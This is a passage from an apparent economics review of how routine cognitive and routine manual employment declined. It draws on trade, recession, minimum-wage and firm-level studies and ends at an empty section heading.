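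Since 2012, the weakness in routine employment has been mainly in cognitive jobs. Retail sales jobs held steady at about 7.5 per cent of American employment from 2003 to 2013, then fell to 5.7 per cent by 2023, according to Conversable Economist's *The Changing US Labor Market* (2024). Retail lost 850,000 of these jobs while the economy added more than 19 million. The decline began before the pandemic and then sped up. Office and administrative support, the other large part of the routine cognitive group, shrank by a fifth between 2006 and 2023.

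### Other countries

Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?*, used household surveys to find that routine employment was still declining in fifteen western European countries between 2003 and 2018. But Lewandowski and colleagues cite evidence that occupations with a lot of routine work became more important in recent decades in China and some countries in central and eastern Europe.

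In survey data for 47 countries, workers in poorer countries do more routine work on average, but the pattern depends on the job. Among managers and professionals, work becomes steadily less routine as national income rises. Among clerks and machine operators, work is most routine in middle-income countries and less routine in poorer and richer ones. Because the surveys don't measure routine manual work separately, these results can't show whether factory work or office work accounts for the difference. They suggest that a country may gain routine jobs for a time as it develops, even when cheap computers are available everywhere.

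### Recessions and hiring

Routine manual employment has swung with the business cycle throughout the post-war period, probably because so much of it is in construction and manufacturing. Sales and clerical employment used to be steadier but has become more sensitive to recessions. In Cortes and colleagues' counts, routine manual employment fell in every recession from 1980 onwards and did not recover in the following expansion. Routine cognitive employment began to follow this pattern only with the 1990–91 recession.

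A group of jobs can shrink because more people leave them or because fewer people enter. To separate the two, Cortes and colleagues followed individuals from one month to the next and sorted them into ten states, such as employed in a routine manual job, unemployed after a routine cognitive job, or outside the labour force. The number of people in each state next month depends on the numbers this month and the rates at which people move between states:

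stocks next month = transition rates × stocks this month

They then held one set of rates at its pre-decline average, let the others change as they actually did, and recalculated employment. If much of the decline disappears, the change in that set of rates was important to the decline.

Changes in hiring from unemployment affected the two groups at different times. If unemployed people had continued to find routine manual jobs at the rate of the late 1970s, the fall in routine manual employment would have been 12 per cent smaller up to 2007 and 26 per cent smaller up to 2012. For routine cognitive jobs, with the 1980s as the benchmark, the figures were zero and 38 per cent. Unemployed people's greater difficulty in finding office and sales work therefore does not explain the small decline in those jobs before 2007, but it does help explain the decline after the Great Recession.

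About half of the combined effect arose because people who had lost a routine job became less likely to find another of the same kind. Movement into work from outside the labour force also slowed. If that rate had stayed at its earlier level, the fall in routine manual employment would have been about 9 per cent smaller up to 2007 and 18 per cent smaller up to 2012. The rates during recessions made little difference to the thirty-year decline, because recessions are short. Jobs disappeared quickly in downturns and did not return because hiring was weak in the years afterwards.

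One explanation is that recessions are a convenient time to automate. When demand is low, a firm loses less output by reorganising, and it may be laying people off anyway. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2018) studied American job vacancies and found that employers' skill requirements became less routine in the areas where the Great Recession was most severe. Capital investment also rose in those areas, which fits the idea that firms were replacing routine labour with machines. But Rabensteiner and Guschanski point out that the study does not directly examine changes in the mix of occupations. Employers can also ask for more skills because they have more applicants to choose from, although that would not explain the rise in investment.

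Western Europe followed a different course. Rabensteiner and Guschanski compared industries by how far their output fell during the Great Recession. A severe shock (the ninetieth percentile) raised the annual growth of routine employment by around 2 percentage points relative to a mild one (the tenth). Investment in computers and other capital fell in the same industries, so firms there seem to have postponed automation. The slowdown in automation was smaller where labour markets were less regulated, which may be why American firms behaved differently. These estimates are for routine jobs as a whole, so European offices and factories could have responded in opposite ways.

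### Who held the jobs

The two groups employ different people. The table gives Cortes and colleagues' averages for 1990 to 2012.

| | Routine cognitive | Routine manual |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 36% | 84% |
| Did not finish high school | 8% | 22% |
| College graduates | 20% | 6% |
| Average age | 39.0 | 39.1 |

Women do more routine manual work than men according to the DOT scores, but men hold more than four-fifths of routine manual jobs under the measure used here. Each result is correct for its own measure, though only the second describes who was exposed to the decline of production and construction work.

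The people most affected also differ between the two kinds of routine work. Moves into routine manual jobs became rarer, and moves from these jobs out of the labour force became more common, above all for men, the young and people with little education. The chance of moving from unemployment into routine cognitive work fell most for women, white people, those of prime working age and the better educated. *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* (Cortes, 2019) likewise traces the loss of routine employment to men with low levels of education and women with intermediate levels.

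Routine employment would have fallen somewhat even if people of a given age and education had remained as likely to hold routine jobs, because the population was becoming older and better educated. Cortes and colleagues calculate that these changes account for at most 30 per cent of the fall in routine manual employment and less than 10 per cent of the fall in routine cognitive employment. The loss of office and sales jobs is therefore even harder to attribute to a changing supply of workers than the loss of routine manual jobs.

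Autor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by running their regressions separately by education level. Between 1980 and 1998, computer adoption was associated with large declines in both kinds of routine work among high-school graduates, with coefficients of −28.2 for cognitive and −25.5 for manual work. Among college graduates the estimates were small and not significant, probably because few of them did routine work to begin with. Replacing high-school graduates with college graduates would not by itself explain why the work of the remaining high-school graduates changed.

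DOT scores for routine work fell far more for women than for men. From 1970 to 1998, women's average score for routine cognitive work fell from 58 to 42, while men's fell from 51 to 47. For routine manual work, women's fell from 73 to 59 and men's from 45 to 42. Many women entered the labour force in these decades and could go straight into growing occupations, whereas a man already trained as a machinist had more to lose by changing occupation.

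### Wages

Studies that estimate separate wage effects for the two kinds of routine work are much rarer than studies of employment. Cortes finds that men who stayed in routine jobs had much slower long-run wage growth than men who left, even those who left for less skilled non-routine manual jobs. This fits the theory that cheaper machines hold down pay for routine work. But people often change occupation because they have found something better, so the gap probably overstates what those who stayed would have gained by leaving. Cortes also combines office workers with machine operators and covers only men, so the result may reflect machine operators more than office workers.

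Separate evidence on factory workers concerns imports rather than machines. Kim and colleagues linked survey data on wages in American manufacturing plants from 2000 to 2013 to the growth of Chinese imports in each industry. As imports rose, production workers' pay did worse in the commuting zones most exposed to import competition than elsewhere. This is probably because layoffs left many experienced production workers in the most exposed zones looking for similar jobs.

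Kim and colleagues found no sign that production wages changed within surviving plants. The difference arose between plants, so it must have come mostly from plants closing and opening. A researcher who measures automation's effect on wages by following the same firms over time could therefore find stable pay for routine manual workers while average pay in the town was falling.

No comparable estimate covers clerks alone, so we cannot use the available wage studies to rank routine cognitive and routine manual work by pay. Workers who move between offices and factories would also make any such ranking less clear.

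### Did predicted automation do better than the two classes?

Frey and Osborne estimated occupations' probabilities of automation instead of sorting jobs by routine content. In work first published in 2013, they and a group of machine-learning experts judged 37 of 70 occupations to be fully automatable. They then used nine O*NET ratings to extend this judgement to 702 occupations, and put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation.

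Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, tested these probabilities against changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. They asked whether occupations with a higher probability grew more slowly than others, and whether the probability still helped to predict growth once a regression included the classes of routine and non-routine, cognitive and manual work. They did not test whether 47 per cent of jobs had gone, because Frey and Osborne had set out to estimate what machines could technically do, not how employment would change. The table gives three of their regressions. The outcome is the percentage growth in an occupation's employment, the comparison group is non-routine cognitive work, and standard errors are in brackets.

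| | Probability only | Probability and classes | Classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation probability | −6.6 (2.4) | −2.7 (2.9) | |
| Routine cognitive | | −9.0 (3.2) | −10.7 (2.4) |
| Routine manual | | 0.4 (2.4) | −1.0 (2.1) |
| Non-routine manual | | 1.3 (3.7) | 0.1 (3.9) |
| Share of variation explained | 2.4% | 8.4% | 8.2% |

On its own, a higher probability of automation predicted slower growth. An occupation rated certain to be automated grew by 6.6 percentage points less than one rated as having no risk. Controlling for occupation class cut this estimate by more than half and left it indistinguishable from zero. The probability explained almost none of the variation that remained after accounting for class, though the estimate is not precise enough to rule out a modest effect.

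The last column is the most informative for comparing the two kinds of routine work. Routine cognitive employment grew by about 1 per cent over the five years, while routine manual employment grew by about 11 per cent, much the same as both kinds of non-routine work. The gap between the two routine coefficients is 9.7 points. Its standard error cannot exceed 4.4, the sum of the two coefficients' standard errors, so the gap is statistically significant whatever their covariance. This is one of the clearest cases in which merging the two kinds of routine work would mislead, because the merged class would show weak growth when only its office and sales jobs were weak.

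Coelli and Borland also tried the routine task intensity (RTI) index, which combines routine cognitive and routine manual work. It explained 5.3 per cent of the variation in growth, compared with 8.2 per cent for the classes. The comparison is inexact because the index was available for only 666 of the 701 occupations.

Five years of economic expansion is a short period to study. Production and construction jobs were recovering from a severe recession, which may have hidden the effect of new machines on routine manual work. Coelli and Borland's main findings stayed the same when they started the period in 2010 instead, but that year was also close to the bottom of the slump.

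The original labels partly explain the poor forecasts. The experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting a company's performance. The final probabilities were also higher for occupations that require more manual dexterity, even though Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as an obstacle to automation. The number of personal care aides, whom the method put at high risk, grew from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) examine how robotics and language models have since reduced the obstacles that Frey and Osborne identified, so the accuracy of the probabilities may differ in later years.

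### Trade, offshoring and changing demand

Imports are the strongest alternative to automation as an explanation for the loss of routine manual jobs, since most traded goods come from factories. They are unlikely to explain the decline in office work, because the areas most exposed to Chinese imports had slightly fewer clerical jobs than average.

Imports do not explain all of the decline in routine manual employment either. The decline began around 1980, about two decades before imports from China and other low-wage countries surged. When Autor and colleagues controlled for each industry's imports and exports, the relationship between computer investment and routine work before 1998 remained. From 2000 onwards, though, imports and automation affected factories at the same time, so their effects on routine manual work are harder to separate.

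Kim and colleagues estimated how import competition changed the work done in manufacturing plants. They used other rich countries' purchases from China to predict American imports, and found that a 10-point rise in an industry's import penetration (Chinese imports as a share of the American market) lowered plants' routine cognitive scores by 0.053 standard deviations and their routine manual scores by 0.059. The two effects are nearly equal, but the routine cognitive score partly measures machine operators' work, so the similarity does not mean that imports displaced clerks and operators alike.

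Trade can also change how fast firms automate. In places with little exposure to imports, plants that stayed in business cut routine manual work as imports in their industry rose. In the most exposed places, similar plants hardly changed their mix of tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that laid-off workers made routine labour cheap there, so plants could survive with their old production methods. If so, a town with a lot of routine manual work could lose jobs to imports but automate its remaining work more slowly than a town with little import competition.

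Offshoring, in which a firm moves part of its own work abroad, could in principle affect both kinds of routine work, but routine jobs are not always the ones that can move. A cashier's routine work has to be done in the shop, while a doctor abroad can interpret an X-ray, which is not routine. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) compared the effects of technology and offshoring in 16 European countries and found a much bigger role for technology, according to Cavounidis, Dicandia and colleagues in *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016*.

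Evidence from poorer countries suggests a larger role for offshoring in production jobs. Lewandowski and colleagues found that, in these countries, work was more routine in industries that depended more on foreign inputs, especially in low-skilled occupations such as machine operating. For managers and professionals, differences in technology mattered more. These findings are consistent with rich countries having sent some of their repetitive factory work abroad, but poorer countries could also have specialised in such work on their own.

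A third possibility is that changes in what people bought shrank industries with many routine jobs. Autor and colleagues split the fall in each DOT score into a part due to changes within industries and a part due to some industries growing faster than others. The second part accounts for 41 per cent of the fall in routine cognitive work in the 1980s and 27 per cent in the 1990s, but only about 10 per cent of the fall in routine manual work in each decade.

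The decline of manufacturing has surprisingly little effect on the manual figure. Finger dexterity is probably the reason again, since a worker who leaves a clothing factory for a typing job still scores high on it. If the split were based on counts of production jobs, changing demand might well account for more of the change. Kim and colleagues' results on imports also show that technology does not explain all the changes within an industry.

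Cavounidis and colleagues tried to separate technology from demand more formally, with American data from 1960 to 1983 and from 1995 to 2016. In their model, technology makes workers better at using a particular skill instead of replacing them. One of their examples is the IBM Selectric typewriter of 1961, which let secretaries type faster. If firms want only slightly more typed pages when pages become cheaper, they need fewer typists. The effect on an occupation's employment is approximately

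% change in employment = (σ − 1) · (S − S̄) · % change in the skill's productivity

where S is the share of the occupation's skills that the new technology improves, S̄ is the average share among all workers, and σ measures how easily buyers replace one occupation's output with another's. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that routine cognitive skill makes up 50 per cent of a clerk's skills, and that the average is 20 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in the productivity of that skill then lowers clerical employment by 0.5 × 0.3 × 10, or 1.5 per cent. If σ were above 1, clerical employment would grow instead.

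Cavounidis and colleagues estimated from workers' movements between occupations that the productivity of routine cognitive skill and finger dexterity grew quickly, while that of analytical and social skills grew slowly. The pattern was broadly the same in both periods. Technology therefore seems to have reduced the need for both kinds of routine work, even after they allowed for changes in what people bought.

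Cavounidis and colleagues separate changes in demand from changes in productivity by assuming that demand changes affect whole industries, not particular occupations within them. Offshoring breaks this assumption when a firm sends its assembly work abroad but keeps its designers at home, and the model would then record the lost assembly jobs as a gain in productivity. They also intend the demand term to capture the effects of robots as well as trade, so some automation of routine manual work may count as a change in demand. These two errors have opposite effects on the results, and both are likely to be larger for factory work than for office work.

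The recent fall in retail jobs is difficult to classify for a different reason. Self-checkout tills automate part of a cashier's work. When shoppers buy online instead, shops also need fewer cashiers, but warehouses may need more packers and delivery firms more drivers. Cortes and colleagues class cashiers as routine cognitive workers and packers and drivers as routine manual workers, so this shift could contribute to both the weakness of sales work and the growth of manual work since 2013, even if no machine has taken over the cashiers' tasks.

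## What happens to each kind of routine job when the minimum wage rises

When the number of cashiers falls nationally, it is hard to tell whether machines replaced them or shoppers moved online. A rise in the minimum wage gives a cleaner test because it makes low-paid workers more expensive relative to machines in some American states but not in others, while firms in every state can buy much the same machines. Aaronson and Phelan therefore studied which low-paid jobs declined after such rises, and treated the losses as a sign of which work machines could already do.

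### The wage at which a machine pays

Their model adds one feature to the 2003 theory of Autor and colleagues, which is that machines need people to look after them. Output Y is

Y = N_N^α · [R + min(K, C · N_R)]^(1−α)

R is routine labour, such as cashiers, and K is capital that does the same work, measured so that one unit replaces one cashier. N_R is the staff who tend the machines, N_N is the staff who do other non-routine work, and α is a number between zero and one. One attendant can look after C machines, and a machine without an attendant produces nothing. The full cost of a unit of capital is therefore

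r′ = r + w_N / C

where r is the price of the machine and w_N is the attendant's wage. A firm keeps its cashiers while their wage is below r′ and replaces all of them once it is above.

Suppose a self-checkout till costs $7 for each hour of cashier's work it replaces, and one attendant can watch five tills. (These numbers are invented.) If cashiers and attendants both earn a minimum wage of $8, the till costs $8.60 an hour including its share of the attendant's pay (7 + 8/5), so the shop keeps its cashiers. If the minimum wage rises to $9, that cost rises to only $8.80, and the shop switches to self-checkout. The break-even wage is $8.75.

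If α is one half and the shop starts with 100 cashiers and 100 other staff, it can produce the same output with 101 tills, 20 attendants and 99 other staff. Non-routine employment rises from 100 to 119, but total employment falls from 200 to 119. With output fixed and everyone on the minimum wage, the model always predicts a net loss when firms switch, because each attendant replaces more than one cashier. The loss can be fully offset only if jobs also come from another source. In their second study, Aaronson and Phelan give the example of a café whose ordering app frees space behind the counter, so it can sell more coffee and hire more people to make it.

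Like the 2003 theory, the model has only one kind of routine labour. If different machines do routine cognitive and routine manual work, each kind has its own break-even wage, and the same rise in the minimum wage could lift pay above one but not the other.

### Low-paid jobs from 1999 to 2009

For the first study, Aaronson and Phelan used a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers that gives employment by occupation in each state. They concentrated on occupations with average pay below 1.75 times the state's minimum wage, and left out rises of less than about 3 per cent, many of which were automatic adjustments for inflation. In simplified form, their equation for these occupations is

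Δ ln E_js = b · Δ ln W_s + d · (Δ ln W_s · S_j) + controls

E_js is employment in occupation j and state s, W_s is the state's minimum wage, and S_j is the occupation's routine cognitive or routine manual task share, in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient b is the effect of the minimum wage on employment in an occupation with an average share, and d is the extra effect for each standard deviation above it. The controls remove national trends linked to routine work, so a general decline in routine jobs does not count as an effect of the minimum wage. One version compares occupations only within the same state and year, so a weak state economy could produce the result only if it hurt routine jobs more than others.

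Two years after the minimum wage rose by 10 per cent, employment had fallen by 1.3 per cent more in an occupation one standard deviation above average in routine cognitive work than in an average one. (Aaronson and Phelan summarise the effect as about 1.5 per cent.) The difference was 0.9 per cent after one year, and there was no sign of it in the year before the rise. For routine manual work, the estimate after two years was a gain of 0.7 per cent, which is not distinguishable from zero.

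These two results come from separate regressions and differ by 2.0 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 0.7 if their errors are unrelated and at most about 1.0, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Low-paid employment as a whole did not fall measurably, because other low-paid jobs grew, mainly those that involve dealing with people.

Aaronson and Phelan illustrate the result with two large occupations with similar workers. Cashiers are about 1.5 standard deviations above the low-wage average in routine cognitive work, and combined food preparation workers, who include many fast-food staff, are about half a standard deviation below it. A 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage went with a 2.3 per cent fall in the number of cashiers (standard error 0.9) and a 0.1 per cent fall in the number of food preparation workers (standard error 2.5). The second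 estimate is so imprecise that the difference between the occupations is not statistically significant.

Much of the precision in the wider comparison also comes from cashiers. Among all low-paid occupations that were at least one standard deviation above average in routine cognitive work, employment fell by 2.4 per cent after a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage (standard error 0.8). Without the 3.4 million cashiers, the estimate was similar, at 2.6 per cent, but its standard error rose to 1.9. The first study therefore provides strong evidence about cashiers but weaker evidence about other routine cognitive jobs.

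A stricter test compares the same occupation in the same year across states, such as cashiers in Illinois with cashiers in Texas. In this test, the two-year effect shrank to 0.2 per cent and was not significant. But routine cognitive jobs had been growing slightly faster before the minimum wage rose. Relative to that earlier growth, they fell by 1.0 per cent after one year (standard error 0.4) and 0.9 per cent after two (standard error 0.6).

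### Low-paid jobs from 2010 to 2018

Many states raised their minimum wages sharply after 2013, and the price of computing equipment kept falling. The second study, which Aaronson and Phelan published in final form in 2024, repeats the analysis for these years. Because minimum wages had risen relative to other pay, it redefines the lowest-paid group as occupations with average pay below 1.5 times the minimum.

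Between 2010 and 2013, when few minimum wages changed, routine employment followed nearly identical paths in states that later raised their minimum wages and states that did not. From 2014, it fell behind in the states that raised them. Two years after a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage, an occupation one standard deviation above average in routine cognitive work had lost about 2.2 per cent of its employment relative to an average occupation, or 2.1 per cent when the comparison was made within states and years. For routine manual work, the loss was 1.7 per cent. Occupations with more interpersonal work, such as waiting at tables or looking after children, gained 2.4 per cent for each standard deviation, but with a standard error of 1.2.

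Aaronson and Phelan again estimated each effect in a separate regression, but both effects would probably have remained in a joint regression. If the cognitive and manual shares were as weakly correlated as in the first study, separate estimates of −2.1 and −1.7 would imply joint estimates of about −1.8 and −1.3, although noise in the cognitive share could still explain part of the manual effect.

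Since low-paid routine jobs involve little interpersonal work, the growth in interpersonal jobs is largely the same shift measured a second time. The evidence on total employment is mixed, so it is unclear whether this growth made up for the loss of routine jobs. Low-paid employment was growing faster in states about to raise their minimum wage than in other states, but this was no longer true after the rise. The change amounts to a fall of 1.8 per cent after a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage (standard error 1.0), or 1.2 per cent (standard error 0.9) when the regression controls for routine cognitive work.

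A general decline in physical work does not seem to explain the result for routine manual work. After a minimum wage rise, low-paid occupations with more non-routine physical work did slightly better than average, by a statistically insignificant 0.5 per cent. However, the O*NET score for routine manual work overlaps heavily with other physical work.

The losses also occurred mainly outside the 25 largest metropolitan areas. A 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduced routine jobs, cognitive and manual combined, by 1.7 per cent in the smaller areas and had no clear effect in the largest. Aaronson and Phelan could not explain the difference. Low-paid jobs in large and small cities involved almost the same mix of tasks, and the minimum wage was about equally high relative to local pay.

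### Did the losses spread to routine manual work?

Aaronson and Phelan conclude that automation affected only routine cognitive jobs before the financial crisis, and both routine cognitive and routine manual jobs afterwards. The table gives the supporting estimates. Each figure is the percentage change in a low-paid occupation's employment two years after a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage, per standard deviation of the task share, with standard errors in brackets.

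| Period and data | Routine cognitive | Routine manual |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2009, first study | −1.3 (0.5) | 0.7 (0.5) |
| 1999–2009, re-estimated in the second study | −0.7 (0.4) | −0.6 (0.5) |
| 2010–2018, survey of employers | −2.1 (0.7) | −1.7 (0.6) |
| 2010–2018, survey of households | −2.1 (0.7) | −2.5 (0.9) |

The contrast in the first study depends on the specification, which weakens the claim. When Aaronson and Phelan re-estimated the earlier decade with the second study's methods, which allow each occupation its own growth rate and treat extreme changes differently, the effect was almost the same for both kinds of routine work (second row). Routine cognitive jobs had also been growing a little faster before the rise, and measured against that growth their loss was 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for routine manual jobs.

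Between the second and third rows, the estimated loss grows by 1.4 points for routine cognitive work and 1.1 points for routine manual work. Each change has a standard error of about 0.8, so neither is significant at the 5 per cent level. A different test, which pooled all the years from 1999 to 2018 and let the effect change steadily over time, favours Aaronson and Phelan's account. In that test, the loss in routine manual jobs after a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage grew by about 0.2 points a year, a statistically significant trend, while the loss in routine cognitive jobs had no significant trend.

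In the model, work that was once safe from automation becomes exposed if machines get cheaper or the minimum wage rises. Aaronson and Phelan compared the growth in the minimum wage's effect on routine manual jobs with the price of electronic tills and with the average minimum wage. Either could explain the growth, though the minimum wage explained it slightly better. But cheaper tills should threaten cashiers most, and cashiers' work is routine cognitive, yet till prices had no significant relationship with the loss of routine cognitive jobs. Till prices fell over much the same years as other things changed, so their link with the manual effect may only reflect those other changes.

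The routine manual result for the 2010s is also less robust than the routine cognitive one. The main regressions give large occupations more weight, and the manual estimate was much weaker without these weights. Employment followed the main pattern in occupations with more than 10,000 workers in a state, but only the routine cognitive effect remained in smaller ones. Equipment makers may design machines for the largest occupations first because those offer the most customers, but the manual result could also reflect something else that happened to a few large occupations.

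When Aaronson and Phelan limited the sample to states that raised their minimum wages every year from 2015 to 2017 and states that never raised them, the manual estimate was −1.5 (0.8), while the cognitive estimate barely changed. But in the household survey, a separate source, the loss was at least as large for routine manual work as for routine cognitive work. There is fairly good evidence that both kinds of low-paid routine work were exposed in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence that routine manual work was unaffected in the previous decade.

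These losses are compatible with Coelli and Borland's finding that routine manual employment grew by about 11 per cent nationally between 2013 and 2018, because an occupation can grow everywhere and still grow more slowly where the minimum wage rises. Coelli and Borland's routine manual class also included many better-paid production and construction workers, whose pay is not affected by the minimum wage.

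### Who lost work

The household survey also records race. Aaronson and Phelan divided workers into those who identified as White or Asian and everyone else, whom they call non-Asian people of color. Nearly two-thirds of this second group are Black. The table gives the percentage change in low-paid employment two years after a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage. The last two rows give the change per standard deviation of the task share.

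| | Non-Asian people of color | White and Asian workers |
|---|---|---|
| All low-paid jobs | −6.4 (1.8) | 0.1 (0.9) |
| Routine jobs | −5.5 (1.8) | −2.6 (1.0) |
| Interpersonal jobs | 4.9 (2.1) | 3.4 (0.9) |

When the minimum wage rose, both non-Asian people of color and White and Asian workers moved from routine towards interpersonal work, but only non-Asian people of color lost jobs overall. This gap was absent in the decade to 2009. Only about 7 per cent of it came from differences in the jobs the two groups held at the start, and most of it arose because workers in similar occupations fared differently. In the most routine half of low-paid occupations, non-Asian people of color lost far more employment than White and Asian workers did.

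Aaronson and Phelan suspect that discrimination explains the additional losses among non-Asian people of color, since many of the growing jobs involve contact with customers. They compared states using a survey index of racial resentment. In a state where resentment had not changed since the 1990s, the estimated loss for this group was 1.9 per cent and not statistically significant. In a state with an average increase in resentment, it was 6.4 per cent. States where resentment grew may differ in other ways, so the comparison supports their explanation but does not prove it. The estimates by race also use the combined share of routine cognitive and routine manual work, so they cannot show which kind the additional losses came from.

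### Machines, other workers or other countries

Neither study includes data on whether employers adopted machines. A minimum-wage rise could reduce routine employment in several ways besides automation, some of which are easier to rule out than others.

Employers might replace routine workers with other workers rather than machines. If non-routine staff earn more than the minimum, a rise makes routine staff more expensive by comparison, and a firm may shift work to the non-routine staff. Aaronson and Phelan reduce this problem by comparing occupations with similar pay, because a rise affects their labour costs by similar amounts. They also followed individual workers in a government household survey for a year. Two years after a 10 per cent rise, low-paid workers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to be in an occupation with a lot of routine cognitive work (standard error 0.9), but they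 were no less likely to have a job. If the same people are moving into other low-paid work, employers are probably not replacing them with different kinds of workers.

This evidence could also reflect employers reorganising the same staff. A restaurant that tells its cashiers to cook as well as take orders may report them as food preparation workers, which reduces the number of cashiers without any automation. Aaronson and Phelan also cite research by Jeffrey Clemens, Lisa Kahn and Jonathan Meer, who found that firms immediately asked for older and better-educated applicants for entry-level jobs after minimum-wage rises. Firms can raise their hiring requirements in this way alongside automation or instead of it.

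Workers in routine cognitive jobs also gained less from the higher minimum. Two years after a 10 per cent rise, pay was up by 4.1 per cent for low-paid workers in occupations with an average amount of routine cognitive work, but by only about 2.4 per cent for those in jobs like cashier. Workers in routine manual jobs had no such wage penalty. But in one estimate in the appendix, workers in occupations one standard deviation higher in routine manual work were 1.4 percentage points less likely to remain employed two years after a 10 per cent rise (standard error 0.6). This is one significant result among many insignificant ones, so it may be due to chance.

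Offshoring is unlikely to explain the routine cognitive effect in the lowest-paid jobs, because few of them could move abroad. Aaronson and Phelan ran a regression that included both routine cognitive work and an index of how easily a job could move abroad. In the lowest-paid jobs, adding the index reduced the routine cognitive effect from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent, and it remained significant. In the next pay group, with average wages of 1.75 to 2.5 times the minimum, the effect fell from 1.6 to 0.6 per cent and was no longer significant. The two measures had a correlation of 0.56 in that group, which is too high to separate their effects well.

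That second group contains most of the office jobs usually associated with routine cognitive work, such as bookkeeper, data entry clerk and bank teller. From 2010 to 2018, minimum-wage rises had no measurable effect on routine cognitive jobs above the lowest pay group. The minimum-wage results therefore mostly concern routine work in shops, hotels and entertainment venues, and cannot show whether software was replacing better-paid clerks.

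Customers might also have bought less from businesses that employ many routine workers, if those businesses raised their prices most. Controlling for changes in each industry made little difference to the movement of workers out of routine cognitive jobs, which counts against this explanation.

The losses appeared gradually over two years, which fits investment in machines. In the employer survey, each year's figures average three years of responses, which could create a delay by itself. But the household survey has no such averaging, and most of the effect there still came in the second year.

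Direct evidence of adoption would be more conclusive, but the United States has no nationally representative data on spending on automation. Aaronson and Phelan cite six studies of what firms spent on equipment after minimum-wage rises, most of which found faster adoption of labour-saving capital. In *People versus Machines* (2018), Grace Lordan and David Neumark also inferred automation from changes in jobs and found a pattern consistent with machines replacing low-paid workers. They treated automatable jobs as a single category, so their study supports the general mechanism but does not show whether cognitive or manual work was more exposed.

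## Staffing inside existing firms

Unlike the minimum-wage studies, surveys of individual firms sometimes record whether employers bought machines. They also show whether a kind of job declined because firms changed their staffing or because firms with many such jobs shrank relative to other firms. Most of this research combines routine cognitive and routine manual work, but two British studies estimate results for each separately.

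### Why a growing firm can employ fewer clerks

Suppose a firm employs 200 people, of whom 50 are clerks. It installs software that reduces the clerical work on each order by 30 per cent, and its lower costs help it sell 20 per cent more. If the rest of its staff grows in line with sales, it now needs 42 clerks (50 × 0.7 × 1.2) and 180 other people. Its total staff has grown by 11 per cent, but it employs 16 per cent fewer clerks, and their share of the total has fallen from 25 to 19 per cent.

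Sales would have to grow by 43 per cent for the firm to keep all 50 clerks. If sales grew faster than that, the firm would hire more clerks, though they would still be a smaller share of its staff than before. Clerks can therefore appear to lose out in a study of employment shares but not in a study of job numbers.

Growth at one firm can also come at the expense of its competitors. *Job Composition and Its Effect on UK Firms in the Digital Era* (Sánchez Barrioluengo, 2019) cites research by Koch and colleagues in which firms that adopted robots added jobs, while firms that did not adopt them lost many. Job growth among adopters therefore does not show that total employment rose.

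### Changes within firms and between them

Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg (2022), in *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers*, used German social security records to find out where routine jobs disappeared. Routine occupations fell from 41.6 per cent of employment in 1992 to 32.4 per cent in 2010. For firms that survived from the start of a period to its end, the change in the routine share is

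ΔS = Σ_j ω_j · ΔS_j + Σ_j Δω_j · S_j + Σ_j Δω_j · ΔS_j

where S_j is firm j's routine share at the start and ω_j is its share of employment at the start. The first term is the change within firms. The second is the effect of routine-intensive firms growing more slowly than others, and the third captures whether the firms that changed their staffing most also grew faster or slower. The table adds the effect of firms opening and closing. Figures are in percentage points.

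| | 1992–98 | 1998–2004 | 2004–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change within firms | −3.3 | −2.8 | −1.9 |
| Slower growth of routine-intensive firms | −1.9 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| Both together | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Firms opening and closing | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Total | −4.1 | −2.9 | −2.2 |

Changes within firms account for at least 80 per cent of the total in each period. Differences in growth can still matter, because the second and third rows largely cancel out. The third row is positive because large firms tended both to cut their routine share more and to grow more slowly.

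Battisti and colleagues combine routine cognitive and routine manual work in one group, which includes people who file documents and keep accounts as well as people who feed machines and manufacture goods. The combined figures would not show a difference in how the two kinds of jobs were lost, even if clerical job losses occurred almost entirely within surviving firms while many factory jobs were lost through closures.

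*De-Routinization in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Arntz, Genz and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict this result. The researchers interviewed managers at 2,032 German workplaces in 2016 and linked the answers to staff records. The managers estimated how much of their equipment, then and five years earlier, was manual (such as drills and telephones), digital (such as computers and industrial robots) or at the frontier (such as smart factories and cloud computing). The researchers combined these answers with estimates of each workplace's capital and classified each workplace by the type of equipment it had invested in most. The classification therefore depends partly on managers' memories.

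Between 2011 and 2016, the share of employment in routine jobs fell by about 2.4 percentage points. The share in non-routine cognitive jobs rose by 1.8 points and the share in non-routine manual jobs by 0.6. Arntz and colleagues combine routine cognitive and routine manual work throughout, although the German job requirements they use to score occupations distinguish the two.

As a group, workplaces that had invested mainly in frontier technology had the largest fall in routine share. But the average workplace in the group raised its routine share by 1.85 points, an increase not distinguishable from zero. The group's share fell because its larger workplaces cut their routine share and because those that already had few routine jobs grew faster. The change in routine share was 5.8 points lower in frontier adopters with 200 or more employees than in those with fewer than ten. Frontier adopters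 with a non-routine cognitive share 10 points higher in 2011 grew by about 2.7 per cent more over the five years.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because Battisti and colleagues weight firms by employment, while Arntz and colleagues count each firm equally in this part of their calculation. If one firm with 900 employees cut its routine share by 5 points and ten firms with 10 employees each raised theirs by 1 point, Battisti and colleagues would report an average fall within firms of 4.4 points. Arntz and colleagues would report an average rise of about 0.5 points and attribute the national fall to differences between large and small firms, even though the large firm's staffing decisions explain the decline in both cases.

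### What happened to people in routine jobs

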